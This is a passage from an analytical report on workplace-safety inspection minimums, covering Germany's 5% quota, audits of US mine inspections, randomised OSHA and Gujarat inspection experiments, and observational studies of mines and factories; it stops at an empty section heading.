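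The strict definition stops states from using quick visits to reach 5%, which is the most obvious way to game the quota. But an inspector can raise the state's rate by spending a day at an accountancy firm, and not by returning to a dangerous factory to check whether the owner has repaired a press. Visits to building sites don't count either, although the hazards there are often serious and short-lived. A state that is far behind on its quota therefore has a reason to move staff away from follow-up visits and building sites.

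In 2022 the German states carried out inspections with system assessment at only 0.84% of establishments, so they needed about six times as many to comply. At the end of 2025 members of the federal parliament asked which states would miss the target and what the consequences would be. The federal government replied, without naming a penalty, that the states had promised to make every effort and that an evaluation would follow in 2027.

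### Bavaria's arithmetic

Bavaria has 366,180 establishments, so 5% comes to 18,309 inspections a year. It managed 4,690 in 2025, a rate of about 1.3%. The shortfall is 13,619 inspections. If each takes ten hours, and a full-time post provides 1,500 hours of inspection a year, the state needs

(13,619 × 10) ÷ 1,500 ≈ 90

more posts. It has created 14. These can carry out about 2,100 inspections a year between them, which would bring Bavaria to roughly 1.9% if they all came on top of the staff who did the work in 2025.

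The result depends heavily on the figure of ten hours per inspection. If a Bavarian inspection took three eight-hour days, like Bremen's in 2019, the state would need about 218 more posts. Bavaria could also shorten its inspections. The 2025 inspections used the equivalent of about 31 posts. Adding the 14 new posts would give the state about 68,000 hours a year, or about 3.7 hours for each of 18,309 inspections, including preparation and the report. The federal rule lists what an inspector has to check but sets no minimum time, so a state might try inspections this short.

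Lawmakers from Bavaria's two governing parties want to abolish the quota. In *Starre Mindestbesichtigungsquote abschaffen* (Streibl, Locke and colleagues, 2026), a February 2026 motion in the state parliament, they asked the Bavarian government to press for its repeal at federal level and for inspections based purely on risk. They argued that the quota forces inspectors into many establishments with little potential for harm, that it takes up a great deal of the states' staff and money, and that the pressure to meet it can make inspections superficial. They noted that Bavaria's inspection rate was only 0.32% in 2022, and that when the federal government proposed the law in 2020, the states very roughly estimated they would need 630 extra posts nationwide.

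The worry about superficial visits is reasonable, as the 3.7 hours suggest, but it is as much an argument for hiring inspectors as for dropping the target. The claim about low-risk establishments is less convincing. German law already requires the states to consider how dangerous establishments are when choosing which to inspect, and a state with enough hazardous workplaces can fill its 5% with only those. The quota forces inspectors to visit offices only once they have visited all the more dangerous places that year. That would happen in Bavaria only if it had fewer than 18,309 establishments worth a visit, and the motion gave no count of such establishments.

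The trade unions draw the opposite conclusion from the same risk-based selection. The German Trade Union Confederation (DGB) commented on the draft rule in August 2023. Its *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf des Bundesministeriums für Arbeit und Soziales* warned that whole industries with a reputation for low risk might never be inspected, and that a backward-looking risk formula can miss new hazards. The DGB considers active, wide-ranging inspection necessary for an effective system and for equal protection across the country. It supported counting only one visit per establishment, because this spreads inspectors over as many employers as possible. It also wanted the authorities to publish what inspectors find as well as how often they visit.

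The DGB's concern about neglected industries supports the 10% lottery in the previous section's example more than it supports the German quota. The federal rule does not reserve any visits for random selection, so a state could comply fully by inspecting the same 5% of establishments, the most hazardous ones, every year. If it instead inspected all its establishments in turn, it would visit each one once every 20 years.

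The 2027 evaluation is due to compare the states' methods and to consider whether to raise the quota, as the DGB hopes. It will also look at minimum standards and possible targets for the inspectors' other work, which might reduce the incentive to neglect building sites. By then the states will have only one full year of results under the requirement. The data they send to the federal office cover the date of each inspection, the size and industry of the establishment, and the state of its safety organisation and risk assessment. These data should show whether the extra inspections went to dangerous workplaces.

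### How completely US inspectors cover the mines

The US Mine Act of 1977 sets the oldest and most demanding of the three minimums. It requires the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) to inspect every underground mine in its entirety at least four times a year, and every surface mine at least twice. MSHA told Congress that it completed all of these inspections in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, and all but one in 2021.

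The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023) examined 78,598 inspections that MSHA recorded in fiscal years 2018 to 2021 and estimated that MSHA had failed to complete 1,589 required inspections at 1,154 mines. The auditors used two methods to reach this estimate.

First, the auditors took the mines whose official status had not changed during the period and compared the inspections each one needed with those it received. Inspectors had missed nine required inspections. In another 982 cases, they had gone to the mine, found that it was not operating and left, and MSHA had cancelled the requirement. The agency's leaders argued that an attempted inspection could substitute for a real one. The auditors disagreed, because nobody had inspected the mine. The problem arises partly because MSHA is not allowed to warn a mine that inspectors are coming, so they sometimes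 arrive at a quarry that works only a few days a week and find it closed.

The auditors also checked the time sheets. A full inspection of the mines in question often took between 8 and 40 hours. The auditors found 814 inspections recorded as complete for which inspectors had logged less than an hour in total or on site, and in many cases no time at all. MSHA had needed 598 of these to meet its legal minimum. Most were probably also cases where an inspector had visited an idle mine and forgotten to relabel the visit.

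The 1,589 come to about 2% of the inspections on record, so the mandate still produced far more complete coverage than anything in German or general American workplace inspection. It did so during the pandemic, even though MSHA estimated that it had lost 26,912 days of inspectors' time to the pandemic by October 2022. But 1,589 is a minimum, because the auditors had to leave out more than 9,000 mines that had changed status. The records were too unreliable to test them.

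Status is the larger weakness, because it determines how many inspections a mine is due. The Mine Act makes no exceptions for inactive mines, but MSHA created its own by sorting mines into seven status categories, four of which require no inspections: new, temporarily idle, abandoned, and abandoned and sealed. Exempting empty mines is sensible, but people were working at some of the exempt ones. The auditors found 57 "abandoned" mines that had reported a total of more than 195,000 hours of work, and ten "new" ones that had reported over 1.7 million. Over the four years, operators reported 92 accidents and injuries, some of them fatal, at mines that officially needed no inspection. Inspectors were supposed to check that idle mines were idle, but in four years they did not visit 143 of the 291 on the list. MSHA officials said they did not have enough staff.

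Local offices had also moved more than 6,000 mines straight from "new" to "intermittent", which halves the number of inspections a surface mine must receive. The auditors reviewed first-year working hours for 909 of these mines and concluded that about 38% did not qualify as intermittent. Misclassifying mines did not lower the completion rate, because it reduced the number of inspections required as well as the number done.

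Congress could not see MSHA's inspection shortfall, because the agency chose the categories, kept the records and calculated its own completion rate. This weakens the argument that under a legal minimum, an agency without enough inspectors will visibly break the law. It took an outside auditor with access to time sheets to find the shortfall. The Office of Inspector General had already reported an overstated completion rate and vague status rules in 2011, and MSHA had responded with new criteria, a spreadsheet for applying them and a report to flag doubtful cases. By the second audit, MSHA had changed the criteria twice without updating the spreadsheet, and only three of its 15 districts were using the report.

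## What randomised experiments found

Researchers can test whether inspections prevent harm when regulators choose sites at random, but not from official records alone. Safety and pollution regulators in California, the US federal government and the Indian state of Gujarat have all chosen some inspections at random, and researchers have compared later outcomes at the inspected sites with those at similar sites. In the United States, a visit to a dangerous workplace seems to cut injuries by somewhat less than a tenth for several years. In Gujarat, doubling the number of visits to factories barely improved their compliance with pollution limits.

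### Random inspections in California

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, studied 409 of the selected firms, all with a single site and at least ten employees. They matched each one with a firm in the same industry and region that Cal/OSHA had not recently inspected, choosing the closest in size if several qualified.

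They measured injuries through workers' compensation claims, because inspections can change how many injuries employers record in their OSHA logs but give nobody a new reason to file or withhold a claim. As an example of such a change in recording, Levine (2012) said in testimony to Congress about the study that reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled in the late 1980s after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping.

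The inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs than the matched firms. The improvement lasted at least five years, as long as the researchers could follow it. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2% to 18% for the number of injuries and 8% to 51% for their cost. Inspections may reduce severe injuries more than minor ones, which would explain why costs fell further, but the intervals overlap and the difference could be chance.

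The researchers also looked for damage to the businesses. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, against 5.6% of the matched firms, a difference small enough to be chance. Levine's testimony gave these estimates for the firms' growth:

| Outcome | Estimated effect of inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Payroll | +0.5% | −2% to +3% |
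| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

The data make a job loss of more than about half a per cent unlikely, but a fall in sales of several per cent would be hard to detect.

Levine estimated that one inspection saves very roughly $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years, for firms that averaged 34 employees. That figure assumes that all injury costs fall by 26%. If they fell only as much as the number of injuries, the savings would be about $83,000.

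The study falls somewhat short of the clinical trial Levine compared it to, because Cal/OSHA picked the inspected firms at random but the researchers picked the comparison firms. The researchers did not know which list Cal/OSHA had drawn from, so they could not identify the firms that were eligible but not selected. Inspectors also had some discretion over which selected firms they visited, so the comparison group may include firms they skipped. CLEAR, the US Labor Department's service for rating research, therefore classes the design as non-experimental and the evidence as moderate. The two groups did have similar injury levels and trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

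The 9.4% figure measures only the corrective effect of a visit, because firms in both groups faced the threat of one. Levine told Congress that the method does not measure how the threat of inspection affects other workplaces. The method also compares one visit with none, so it cannot show what a second or third visit would add.

This matters when using the result to predict the effect of a higher inspection rate. Suppose a state has 1,000 such firms and adds 50 inspections a year, each at a different firm. After five years, 250 more firms would have had a visit, and those visits would make injuries across the industry about 2.4% lower. The other 750 firms might also become more careful because they saw more inspectors around. The California study does not estimate that effect, which could be zero or larger than the 2.4%.

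### The federal lottery

Federal OSHA ran a larger lottery in its Site-Specific Targeting programme, which lasted from 1999 to 2014. OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year in hazardous industries and ranked them by their injury rates from two years earlier. About 3,500 workplaces with the highest rates went on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary list. Each local office entered the number of inspections it could manage, and software drew that many names at random from the office's part of the primary list. Offices that finished the primary list did the same with the secondary list. Employers learned they were on a list only when an inspector arrived.

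Sites on the primary list averaged a DART rate of 12.8 and those on the secondary list 7.0, compared with 2.3 for all private workplaces. The lottery therefore shows the effect of inspections at sites the regulator had already identified as hazardous.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used the draws from 2001 to 2010. The software chose 6,977 of the 16,141 entries in the sample for inspection. Unlike in California, the researchers knew which sites had lost the draw. They counted serious injuries (those that keep someone off work) in the year of the draw and the next four years.

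Inspectors did not follow the lottery perfectly. After four years they had visited 78% of the chosen sites and 28% of the others, mostly in later years. Dropping the sites where inspectors departed from the draw would spoil the randomisation, because offices may have had reasons for skipping them. The researchers instead compared all the sites the software chose with all those it did not, and divided the difference in injuries by the difference in the share visited. For example, if being chosen raises a site's chance of a visit by 40 percentage points and lowers its injuries by 3.6%, each visit must lower injuries by 9%. This works only if being chosen affects injuries solely through the visit, which is a reasonable assumption here because employers did not know about the draw.

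The size of the effect depends on the analysis. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that helped fund the study, reported the results of the researchers' pre-specified analysis, which are weaker than those the researchers later published.

| Comparison | Years covered | Fall in serious injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen or not, pre-specified analysis | 4 | 3% |
| Chosen or not, published version | 5 | 3.5% |
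| Visited, correcting only for chosen sites that inspectors missed | 4 | 4%, or 0.8 injuries per visit |
| Visited, also correcting for visits to other sites | 5 | 9%, or 2.4 injuries per visit |

Arnold Ventures called the first and third results "highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence" because they narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The published 3.5% has a standard error of 1.7 points, so it is just statistically significant by the usual threshold. The 9% is the best estimate of what a visit does, since the 4% is not adjusted for the many unchosen sites that inspectors visited anyway, but the evidence for it is less solid than a reader might assume from the number. The 9% is close to California's 9.4%, which is somewhat reassuring because the two studies covered different agencies and used different injury data.

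The federal data came from employers' own logs, which the California study had avoided. To check whether this mattered, Johnson and colleagues left out every site that OSHA had cited for poor record-keeping. The effect of being chosen for inspection rose slightly, to 4%, probably because such citations make employers log more of the injuries that occur.

Inspections look like good value even on the cautious estimate. A visit cost OSHA about $3,400, and the researchers put the cost of a serious injury to society at about $54,000. Preventing 0.8 injuries is therefore worth about $43,000, and preventing 2.4 is worth about $128,000. These figures exclude what employers spent on repairs. As in California, the researchers found no significant effect on sales, employment or business survival.

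A second federal trial was inconclusive. Peto, Hoesly and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program*, randomly divided 2,520 worksites into three equal groups. OSHA was to send one group a letter warning of its high injury rate, send another the letter and an inspector, and leave the third alone. Injury rates in the inspection group were 7.4% below those of its controls, but the confidence interval ran from 24.7% lower to 9.9% higher. That range includes both the 9% reduction found in the larger study and no effect. The letter alone made almost no measurable difference.

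OSHA cancelled the survey that was supposed to supply the trial's injury rates, so the evaluators had to rely on logs that inspectors collected at follow-up visits. They obtained usable rates for only 572 of the 1,265 sites in the inspection comparison. OSHA's website also named control sites as recipients of the warning letter, so those sites may have felt some pressure too.

### Effects on sites that nobody inspected

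The larger lottery also let researchers look for effects beyond the inspected site. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017), in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, examined other sites owned by the same company. An inspection at one site lowered the rate of serious injuries at its sister sites by 2.2% over the next four years, and by 7.7% at those in the same region. Companies have reason to react this way because OSHA can treat a violation as a repeat offence if it has recently cited another of their sites for the same thing. Head offices may also pass on what they learned from the inspector.

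If an inspected site has ten sister sites of equal size, a 2.2% fall in injuries at each adds up to 22% of one site's injuries, more than twice the direct effect of the visit. Estimates that count only the inspected site could therefore greatly understate the effect of inspecting a large company.

The researchers found no such effect on other companies, even those in the same industry and postcode. The estimates all pointed towards fewer injuries, but none came close to statistical significance. One more random inspection nearby may be too small an event for other managers to hear about. The study could not measure how much the existence of OSHA inspections improves workplace safety.

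### Would choosing different sites prevent more injuries?

OSHA's lists ranked sites by their injury rates in a single past year. This is a crude guide to where a visit will help most, because a bad year is partly bad luck and a rate ignores the size of the site. A plant with 50 workers and a rate of 14 injuries per 100 workers has about seven injuries a year, while one with 1,000 workers and a rate of 8 has about 80. If a visit prevents 9% of them, it prevents fewer than one a year at the first plant and about seven at the second.

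Johnson and colleagues used the lottery data to simulate other rules for choosing which sites to inspect. They trained one machine-learning model to predict how many serious injuries a site would have without an inspection, and another to predict how many an inspection would prevent. The available inputs included a site's working hours, industry, past injuries and previous complaints. The researchers trained the models on a random half of the sites and tested them on the other half, repeating this 250 times with different splits. Because the lottery had assigned inspections at random, they could check whether inspections reduced injuries more at the sites the models ranked highest.

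With the same number of inspections, OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the sites where the predicted reduction was largest. Inspecting the sites with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), the three researchers' essay for a general audience, put the gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade, worth nearly $1 billion. The rule based on expected injuries is probably better for a regulator, because it is easier to explain to employers and the agency can later compare its predictions with the injuries that occurred. Predicted reductions are harder to check, because nobody can observe how many injuries an inspection would have prevented at a site that was never inspected.

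These gains come from a simulation, and OSHA might not achieve all of them in practice. Large plants take longer to inspect, and Peto and colleagues reported that visits under the programme lasted from three hours to four weeks. The gains from a rule that favours large sites could therefore be smaller when measured per hour of an inspector's time than per visit.

The simulation also assumes that sites will not behave differently when their risk of a visit changes. The researchers tested this without relying on the lottery, by comparing uninspected sites just above and just below the cut-offs for the two lists. Those just above had faced a risk of inspection about 30 percentage points higher, yet they had no fewer injuries afterwards. Employers did not know whether they were on a list, and the cut-offs usually changed from year to year, so few managers could have noticed that their risk had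 gone up. Managers might well notice if OSHA announced a formula that never picked sites like theirs.

Every site in the simulation already had a high injury rate. The results therefore show how a regulator could choose better among dangerous workplaces, but they don't settle the argument about the minimum inspection rate for apparently safe ones.

### More inspections in Gujarat

An experiment in Gujarat came closer to testing a minimum inspection requirement than the American lotteries did, because it changed how often inspectors visited the same plants over a year, not just whether a site got a visit. Gujarat has strict limits on industrial pollution and rules on how often its Pollution Control Board must inspect, but the Board had too few inspectors to comply. According to J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, the researchers took 960 heavily polluting plants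 and randomly assigned 481 of them to more frequent inspection. Each of the 481 was to get one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average. The other 479 were inspected as before.

The experiment gave the Board the resources for these extra visits but took away its choice of where to make them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues reported in a 2014 working paper that plants in the treatment group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking the pollution rules, a success by the measures that agencies usually publish. But the Board was no more likely to identify extreme polluters, whose emissions were five times the limit. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the final version of the paper, found that the plants increased their compliance only slightly.

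The researchers' explanation is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the Board itself chose which plants to inspect, half of them got less than one visit a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten. It also reserved most of its costly penalties for extreme polluters. An inspection that found a moderate violation usually led to little action, so the plant had little reason to change.

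In a hypothetical group of 100 plants, five pollute so badly that the regulator would punish them severely. It already suspects four of the five and visits them often. If it spreads 200 extra visits evenly, 190 go to plants that it would not punish severely, eight go to the four it already watches, and only two go to the extreme polluter it had missed. Visits and citations rise sharply, but pollution hardly changes.

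To estimate the effect of letting the Board choose which plants to inspect, the team modelled how the Board and the plants respond to each other, using records of about 10,000 dealings between them. In the model, inspections of plants the Board chooses reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This figure is less certain than the experimental result because it depends on the model's assumptions about what the Board knows and how plants weigh penalties against the cost of cleaning up.

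The result suggests that minimum requirements have a drawback when they spread visits evenly over all sites. The drawback is larger when sites differ more and the regulator can tell them apart better. It is probably smaller for underground mines, nearly all of which are dangerous, than for a mixed group of factories. A quota like Germany's, which fixes the number of visits but lets inspectors choose the sites, avoids most of the problem.

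But the experiment does not show that regulators should always have discretion, which helps only if officials use it honestly. Rules exist partly because some officials may favour firms for their own benefit. Duflo and colleagues also found that the Board had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Random visits are one way to gather this information, though apparently an expensive one.

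### Changing who pays the auditor

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes another experiment in Gujarat by the same four economists, which tried to improve the information the regulator received. The state required many polluting plants to have a yearly third-party audit, in which a private firm measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the client.

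The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, so a plant could no longer choose its own auditor or withhold payment. Other technicians visited a random sample of the plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements, a step known as a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

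Under the ordinary system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution moderately, by 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd.

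So honest reports from existing audits reduced pollution more than a large increase in government inspections did, at least in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the audits gave the regulator actual measurements, which it could use to decide which plants to penalise. However, the economists changed several things at once, so it is unclear from their results whether random assignment, the common pool or the back-checks mattered most. Copying only the common pool, for instance, might not produce the same result. The reform also relied on a regulator with the power to punish plants once it knew what they were emitting.

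### What nobody has randomised

These experiments varied which sites inspectors visited, how often they visited, or how auditors were assigned and paid. None changed the inspection rate for a whole industry or region. To measure the threat effect properly, a regulator could choose half of its regions at random, announce that it will double inspections there, and compare injuries at all workplaces in both groups of regions, including workplaces that inspectors never visited. Such a trial would need many regions and several years.

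None of the experiments randomised stoppage orders either, and no other trial seems to have done so. The Gujarat regulator can close plants or cut off their water and electricity, and fear of this may partly explain why its inspections have any effect. But officials chose which plants to close rather than selecting them at random, so the experiments do not measure the effect of closure.

A regulator could run a randomised trial of stoppage orders without leaving lethal machines running. It could choose at random which of its offices train inspectors to use a stricter threshold for stopping work, or which stopped sites get an early return visit. The sample would have to be large, because orders are much rarer than inspections and the deaths they are meant to prevent are rarer still.

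## What observational studies of workplaces found

Observational studies can examine the effect of raising the inspection rate at many sites at once, which none of the randomised experiments tested. The two main studies of US mines seem to conflict. One attributes a large fall in accidents to a modest rise in inspections, while the other finds almost no benefit from very frequent inspection.

### The 2007 drive to inspect every mine

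In October 2007 MSHA announced that it would complete every inspection the law required, which it had been failing to do. It moved inspectors to the offices that needed them most, and they worked nearly 190,000 hours of overtime in a year. Six months earlier it had raised its fines steeply. In an example published with the new rules, the average fine at a Peabody coal mine would have risen from $68 to $586. Gmeiner and Gmeiner (2022), in *Regulation Enforcement*, used the two changes to compare the effects of more inspections with those of higher fines.

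Some local offices raised their inspection rates much more than others. Gmeiner and Gmeiner ranked the offices by the size of the increase and split the mines into two groups at the median. A drop in accidents caused by the extra inspections should appear mainly at mines whose office had a large increase, while a drop caused by something national, such as the higher fines, should appear in both groups.

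| | Surface, large increase | Surface, little or none | Underground, large increase | Underground, little or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections per quarter, April–December 2007 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 1.01 |
| Inspections per quarter, 2008–09 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Accidents per quarter, April–December 2007 | 0.348 | 0.235 | 2.73 | 1.65 |
| Accidents per quarter, 2008–09 | 0.318 | 0.220 | 2.49 | 1.46 |
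| Fall in average accidents | 9% | 6% | 9% | 12% |
| Estimated effect of the drive by the end of 2009 | −42% | None found | −22% | None found |

The estimated effects are much larger than the falls in the averages because they measure changes in trend. At surface mines with a large increase in inspections, accidents were roughly flat before the drive. Afterwards, accidents per quarter fell by 0.073 each year relative to the earlier trend. Over two years that comes to 0.146, or 42% of the 0.348 accidents per quarter before the drive. At underground mines with little or no increase in inspections, accidents were already falling before the drive and kept falling at about the same pace, so Gmeiner and Gmeiner do not attribute the 12% fall there to inspections.

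The method is reasonable, but the size of the result depends heavily on it. An average over two years captures only about half of a steady decline, so a 42% effect by the end of 2009 should lower the average by roughly 21%. The average fell by 9%. The rest of the estimate comes from statistical adjustments, for example for each mine's workforce and its earlier inspections. A plain comparison of averages would show the drive having an effect of two or three percentage points at surface mines and none underground. The estimate also ranges from 22% to 46% at surface mines and from 13% to 25% underground, depending on which quarter the data end in.

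The increase in inspections may also have been smaller than it looks. Gmeiner and Gmeiner report increases of 41% for the surface mines and 11% for the underground ones, but their baseline was the nine months before the drive, when inspection rates were unusually low. Compared with 2004 to early 2007, the increases were only about 16% and 4%. A 4% increase in inspections seems unlikely to have cut underground accidents by a fifth.

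The extra inspections probably reduced accidents, although other events could have contributed. Six miners and three rescuers died at the Crandall Canyon mine in Utah in August 2007, and a deep recession began soon after the drive. However, national events should have affected both groups of mines, and the effect was largest where inspections rose most. It persisted when Gmeiner and Gmeiner used only the part of the increase that they could predict from offices' hiring of inspectors, though this estimate was about 30% smaller at surface mines. The effect was larger when they compared only states that had mines in both groups, which excluded Utah's surface mines. Even so, another regulator should not expect falls of 40% or 20%.

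Gmeiner and Gmeiner attribute the improvement mainly to the threat effect, but accept that inspectors who visit more often also find and correct more hazards. Announcing the drive seems to have mattered less than carrying it out. Mines whose office had the largest backlog had the most reason to expect extra visits, but accidents were more closely related to the visits inspectors made than to the visits managers could have expected.

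### Why higher fines may have changed little

Accidents did not clearly change after the fines went up in April 2007, even though the average fine more than tripled. According to basic deterrence theory, tripling the fine should have a larger effect than raising inspections by 40%. Gmeiner and Gmeiner suggest that managers may treat a small fine as the price of breaking a rule.

Another possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that mine inspectors can stop work. An extra inspection raises the chance of both a fine and a stoppage, whereas a higher fine doesn't change the cost of a stoppage. Suppose a detected violation costs a mine a $200 fine and, on average, $5,000 in lost production. Tripling the fine would raise the total by only about 8%, from $5,200 to $5,600, but 40% more inspections would raise the expected loss by 40%.

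The finding on fines is also fairly weak. There are only nine months of data between the new fines and the first full quarter of the inspection drive, and the margin of error doesn't rule out an immediate fall in accidents of about a sixth at the surface mines with a large increase in inspections. Gmeiner and Gmeiner also cite Li (2020), which found that coal mines did become safer in response to much higher fines for flagrant violations. Such violations are rare but can cost a mine hundreds of thousands of dollars.

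Gmeiner and Gmeiner warn that both results apply only near the conditions in which the changes happened. Fines rose while inspections were still at the old rate, and inspections rose once fines were already high, so nobody observed what more inspections would have done under the old fines. The surface mines with a large increase in inspections went from about 1.4 a year to 1.9, so their results tell us little about the value of a tenth inspection in a year.

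### Mines that inspectors already visited every quarter

Kniesner and Leeth (2004), in *Data Mining Mining Data*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion about American underground coal mines. From 1983 to 1997, the period they studied, the average mine had four to five safety inspections a quarter. The law required at least one a quarter, and one every 5 to 15 days at mines that released a lot of explosive gas. They ran more than 200 regressions with different measures of injuries and enforcement, looking for the result most favourable to the Mine Safety and Health Administration. Only one regression met their criteria for showing that enforcement reduced injuries, and with so many attempts, chance could easily have produced it.

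In the 2003 working paper, Kniesner and Leeth used this one favourable result to calculate that preventing one injury would take 3,584 extra inspections and cost at least $464,000, about twice the benefit. The calculation appears to contain a mistake. The favourable regression implies that 10% more inspections would cut injuries by about 4%. The mines in the sample had about 252,000 inspections and 92,000 injuries over the 15 years, so 25,000 extra inspections would have prevented about 3,800 injuries, or about one for every seven extra inspections. Kniesner and Leeth seem to have counted one fewer injury at each of 572 mines as one fewer injury in total.

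At MSHA's average cost of about $1,500 per inspection, preventing an injury would then cost around $10,000, while Kniesner and Leeth put the benefit at $219,000. They also proposed moving a quarter of the coal enforcement budget to programmes such as heart-disease screening, which they expected to gain miners nearly 700,000 years of life. That would be almost ten extra years for each of the country's 71,000 coal workers from a single year's spending, which is not credible. These problems affect their policy advice but not their main finding that enforcement had no clear effect in nearly all of the regressions.

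The findings of the two mine studies can both be correct for the mines and years they cover. Gmeiner and Gmeiner argue that earlier research measured the corrective effect, while theirs measured the threat effect. This distinction explains only part of the difference in findings, because in their main regressions Kniesner and Leeth examined penalties and stoppage orders at other mines in the same district, which should reveal a threat effect if there is one. Kniesner and Leeth also examined enforcement at the mine itself, but injuries at a mine lead to more inspections there, and they could not separate this from any benefit of the inspections.

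A more convincing explanation is that the threat of inspection hardly changed in the mines Kniesner and Leeth studied. A manager who had seen inspectors every few weeks for years would learn little from one more fine at a neighbouring mine. Constant inspection may have kept all of these mines much safer than they would otherwise have been, but there were no uninspected mines to compare them with. We cannot tell from small fluctuations around a steady inspection rate what would happen if MSHA halved it. The 2007 drive, in contrast, brought a lasting increase that managers could notice.

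Diminishing returns may also have played a part, since the first few inspections of a mine should find the most obvious hazards, but the mine studies provide little direct support for this. Underground mines already had more inspections than surface mines in 2007, yet their accidents fell more relative to the increase in inspections. Kniesner and Leeth looked for a level beyond which more enforcement stops working, and mostly did not find one.

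### Factory inspections with and without penalties

OSHA rarely inspects most factories, so researchers can compare inspected plants with uninspected ones, which they cannot do for underground coal mines. In *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?*, Wayne Gray and John Scholz followed 6,842 large manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985. Injuries fell by 22% in the few years after an inspection that led to a penalty, but did not change after an inspection without one. OSHA penalised only about 8% of these plants in a typical year, so Gray and Scholz estimated that all of its enforcement together reduced injuries in the sample by 2%.

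The effect of inspections on injuries later seemed to disappear. Gray and Mendeloff (2005), in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries, 1979–1998*, estimated that an inspection with a penalty reduced injuries by 19% in 1979–85, 11% in 1987–91 and a statistically insignificant 1% in 1992–98. In an earlier version of the paper, they examined several possible reasons. Employers were increasingly giving injured workers lighter duties instead of time off, and inspections had never reduced the number of these cases. This shift could account for over a third of the decline in the effect, though it is unclear why inspections would prevent only injuries that led to time off. The rising cost of workers' compensation may also have made employers more careful regardless of inspections, but much of the decline remained unexplained.

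The effect reappeared in *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections* (Haviland, Burns and colleagues, 2012), which used workers' compensation records to study single-site manufacturing firms in Pennsylvania from 1998 to 2005. Inspections with penalties reduced injuries by 19–24% a year for two years. The study found no such effect for inspections without penalties, or at workplaces with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees. The mix of workplaces may explain some of the apparent recovery, because Mendeloff and Gray (2005) reported that even in 1992–98, inspections with penalties had an effect at workplaces with up to 250 workers but not at larger ones.

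These results do not show that the fines themselves prevent injuries. OSHA almost always imposes a penalty when an inspector finds a serious violation (the two coincided at least 95% of the time in Gray and Scholz's data), and an inspection that ends without a penalty has usually found little that needs fixing. The benefit could therefore come from the fine, the repair or the shock of being caught. Mendeloff and Gray favour a behavioural explanation, in which an inspection makes managers more attentive to safety in general. This would fit the finding that larger fines alone had little effect in the mines.

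The penalty studies also agree fairly well with the randomised evidence. If half of all inspections led to penalties and cut injuries by 20%, and the other half had no effect, the average inspection would cut injuries by 10%. Studies of the inspection lotteries in California and at federal OSHA found a reduction of about 9%.

### How selection and reporting distort the results

OSHA inspects dangerous plants more often, so Gray and Mendeloff compared changes in injuries instead of their level. That comparison is still biased if inspectors also tend to choose plants that are getting worse. When Gray and his colleagues corrected for this possibility, the estimated benefit of an inspection with a penalty rose by six or seven percentage points in each period. In 1992–98, it rose from about 1% to about 7%. However, the correction needed complete injury records, and in the last period only 860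 plants had them, nearly all large.

Regression to the mean can have the opposite effect. For most of the early 1980s, OSHA inspectors began many visits by checking the injury log, and left if the plant's rate was below the manufacturing average. So the plants that received a full inspection had often just had a bad year. Gray and Mendeloff tried models that allow for this and found it made little difference.

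The log checks also gave employers a reason to record fewer injuries. Gray and Mendeloff cite research by Ruser and Smith, who found signs of such under-reporting at some plants, but only at those that inspectors had not visited. This makes uninspected plants look safer than they are and hides some of the benefit of inspections. OSHA's large record-keeping fines of the late 1980s could also have made inspections look less effective, if the fines led inspected plants in particular to record more of their injuries.

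Gmeiner and Gmeiner assume that mines did not change how they reported accidents after 2007. Mines must report an accident within 15 minutes or face a penalty, and the recorded number fell gradually, whereas a change in reporting would probably have caused a sudden drop. But the number could also have fallen gradually if more and more managers stopped reporting minor accidents, as some might when inspectors visit more often. About 27% of the injuries in the data led to neither time off nor restricted work, and these are probably the easiest to leave out. Deaths are too rare to show which explanation is right, since Kniesner and Leeth's sample contained 428 in 15 years, less than 0.5% of all injuries.

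### What the systematic reviews conclude

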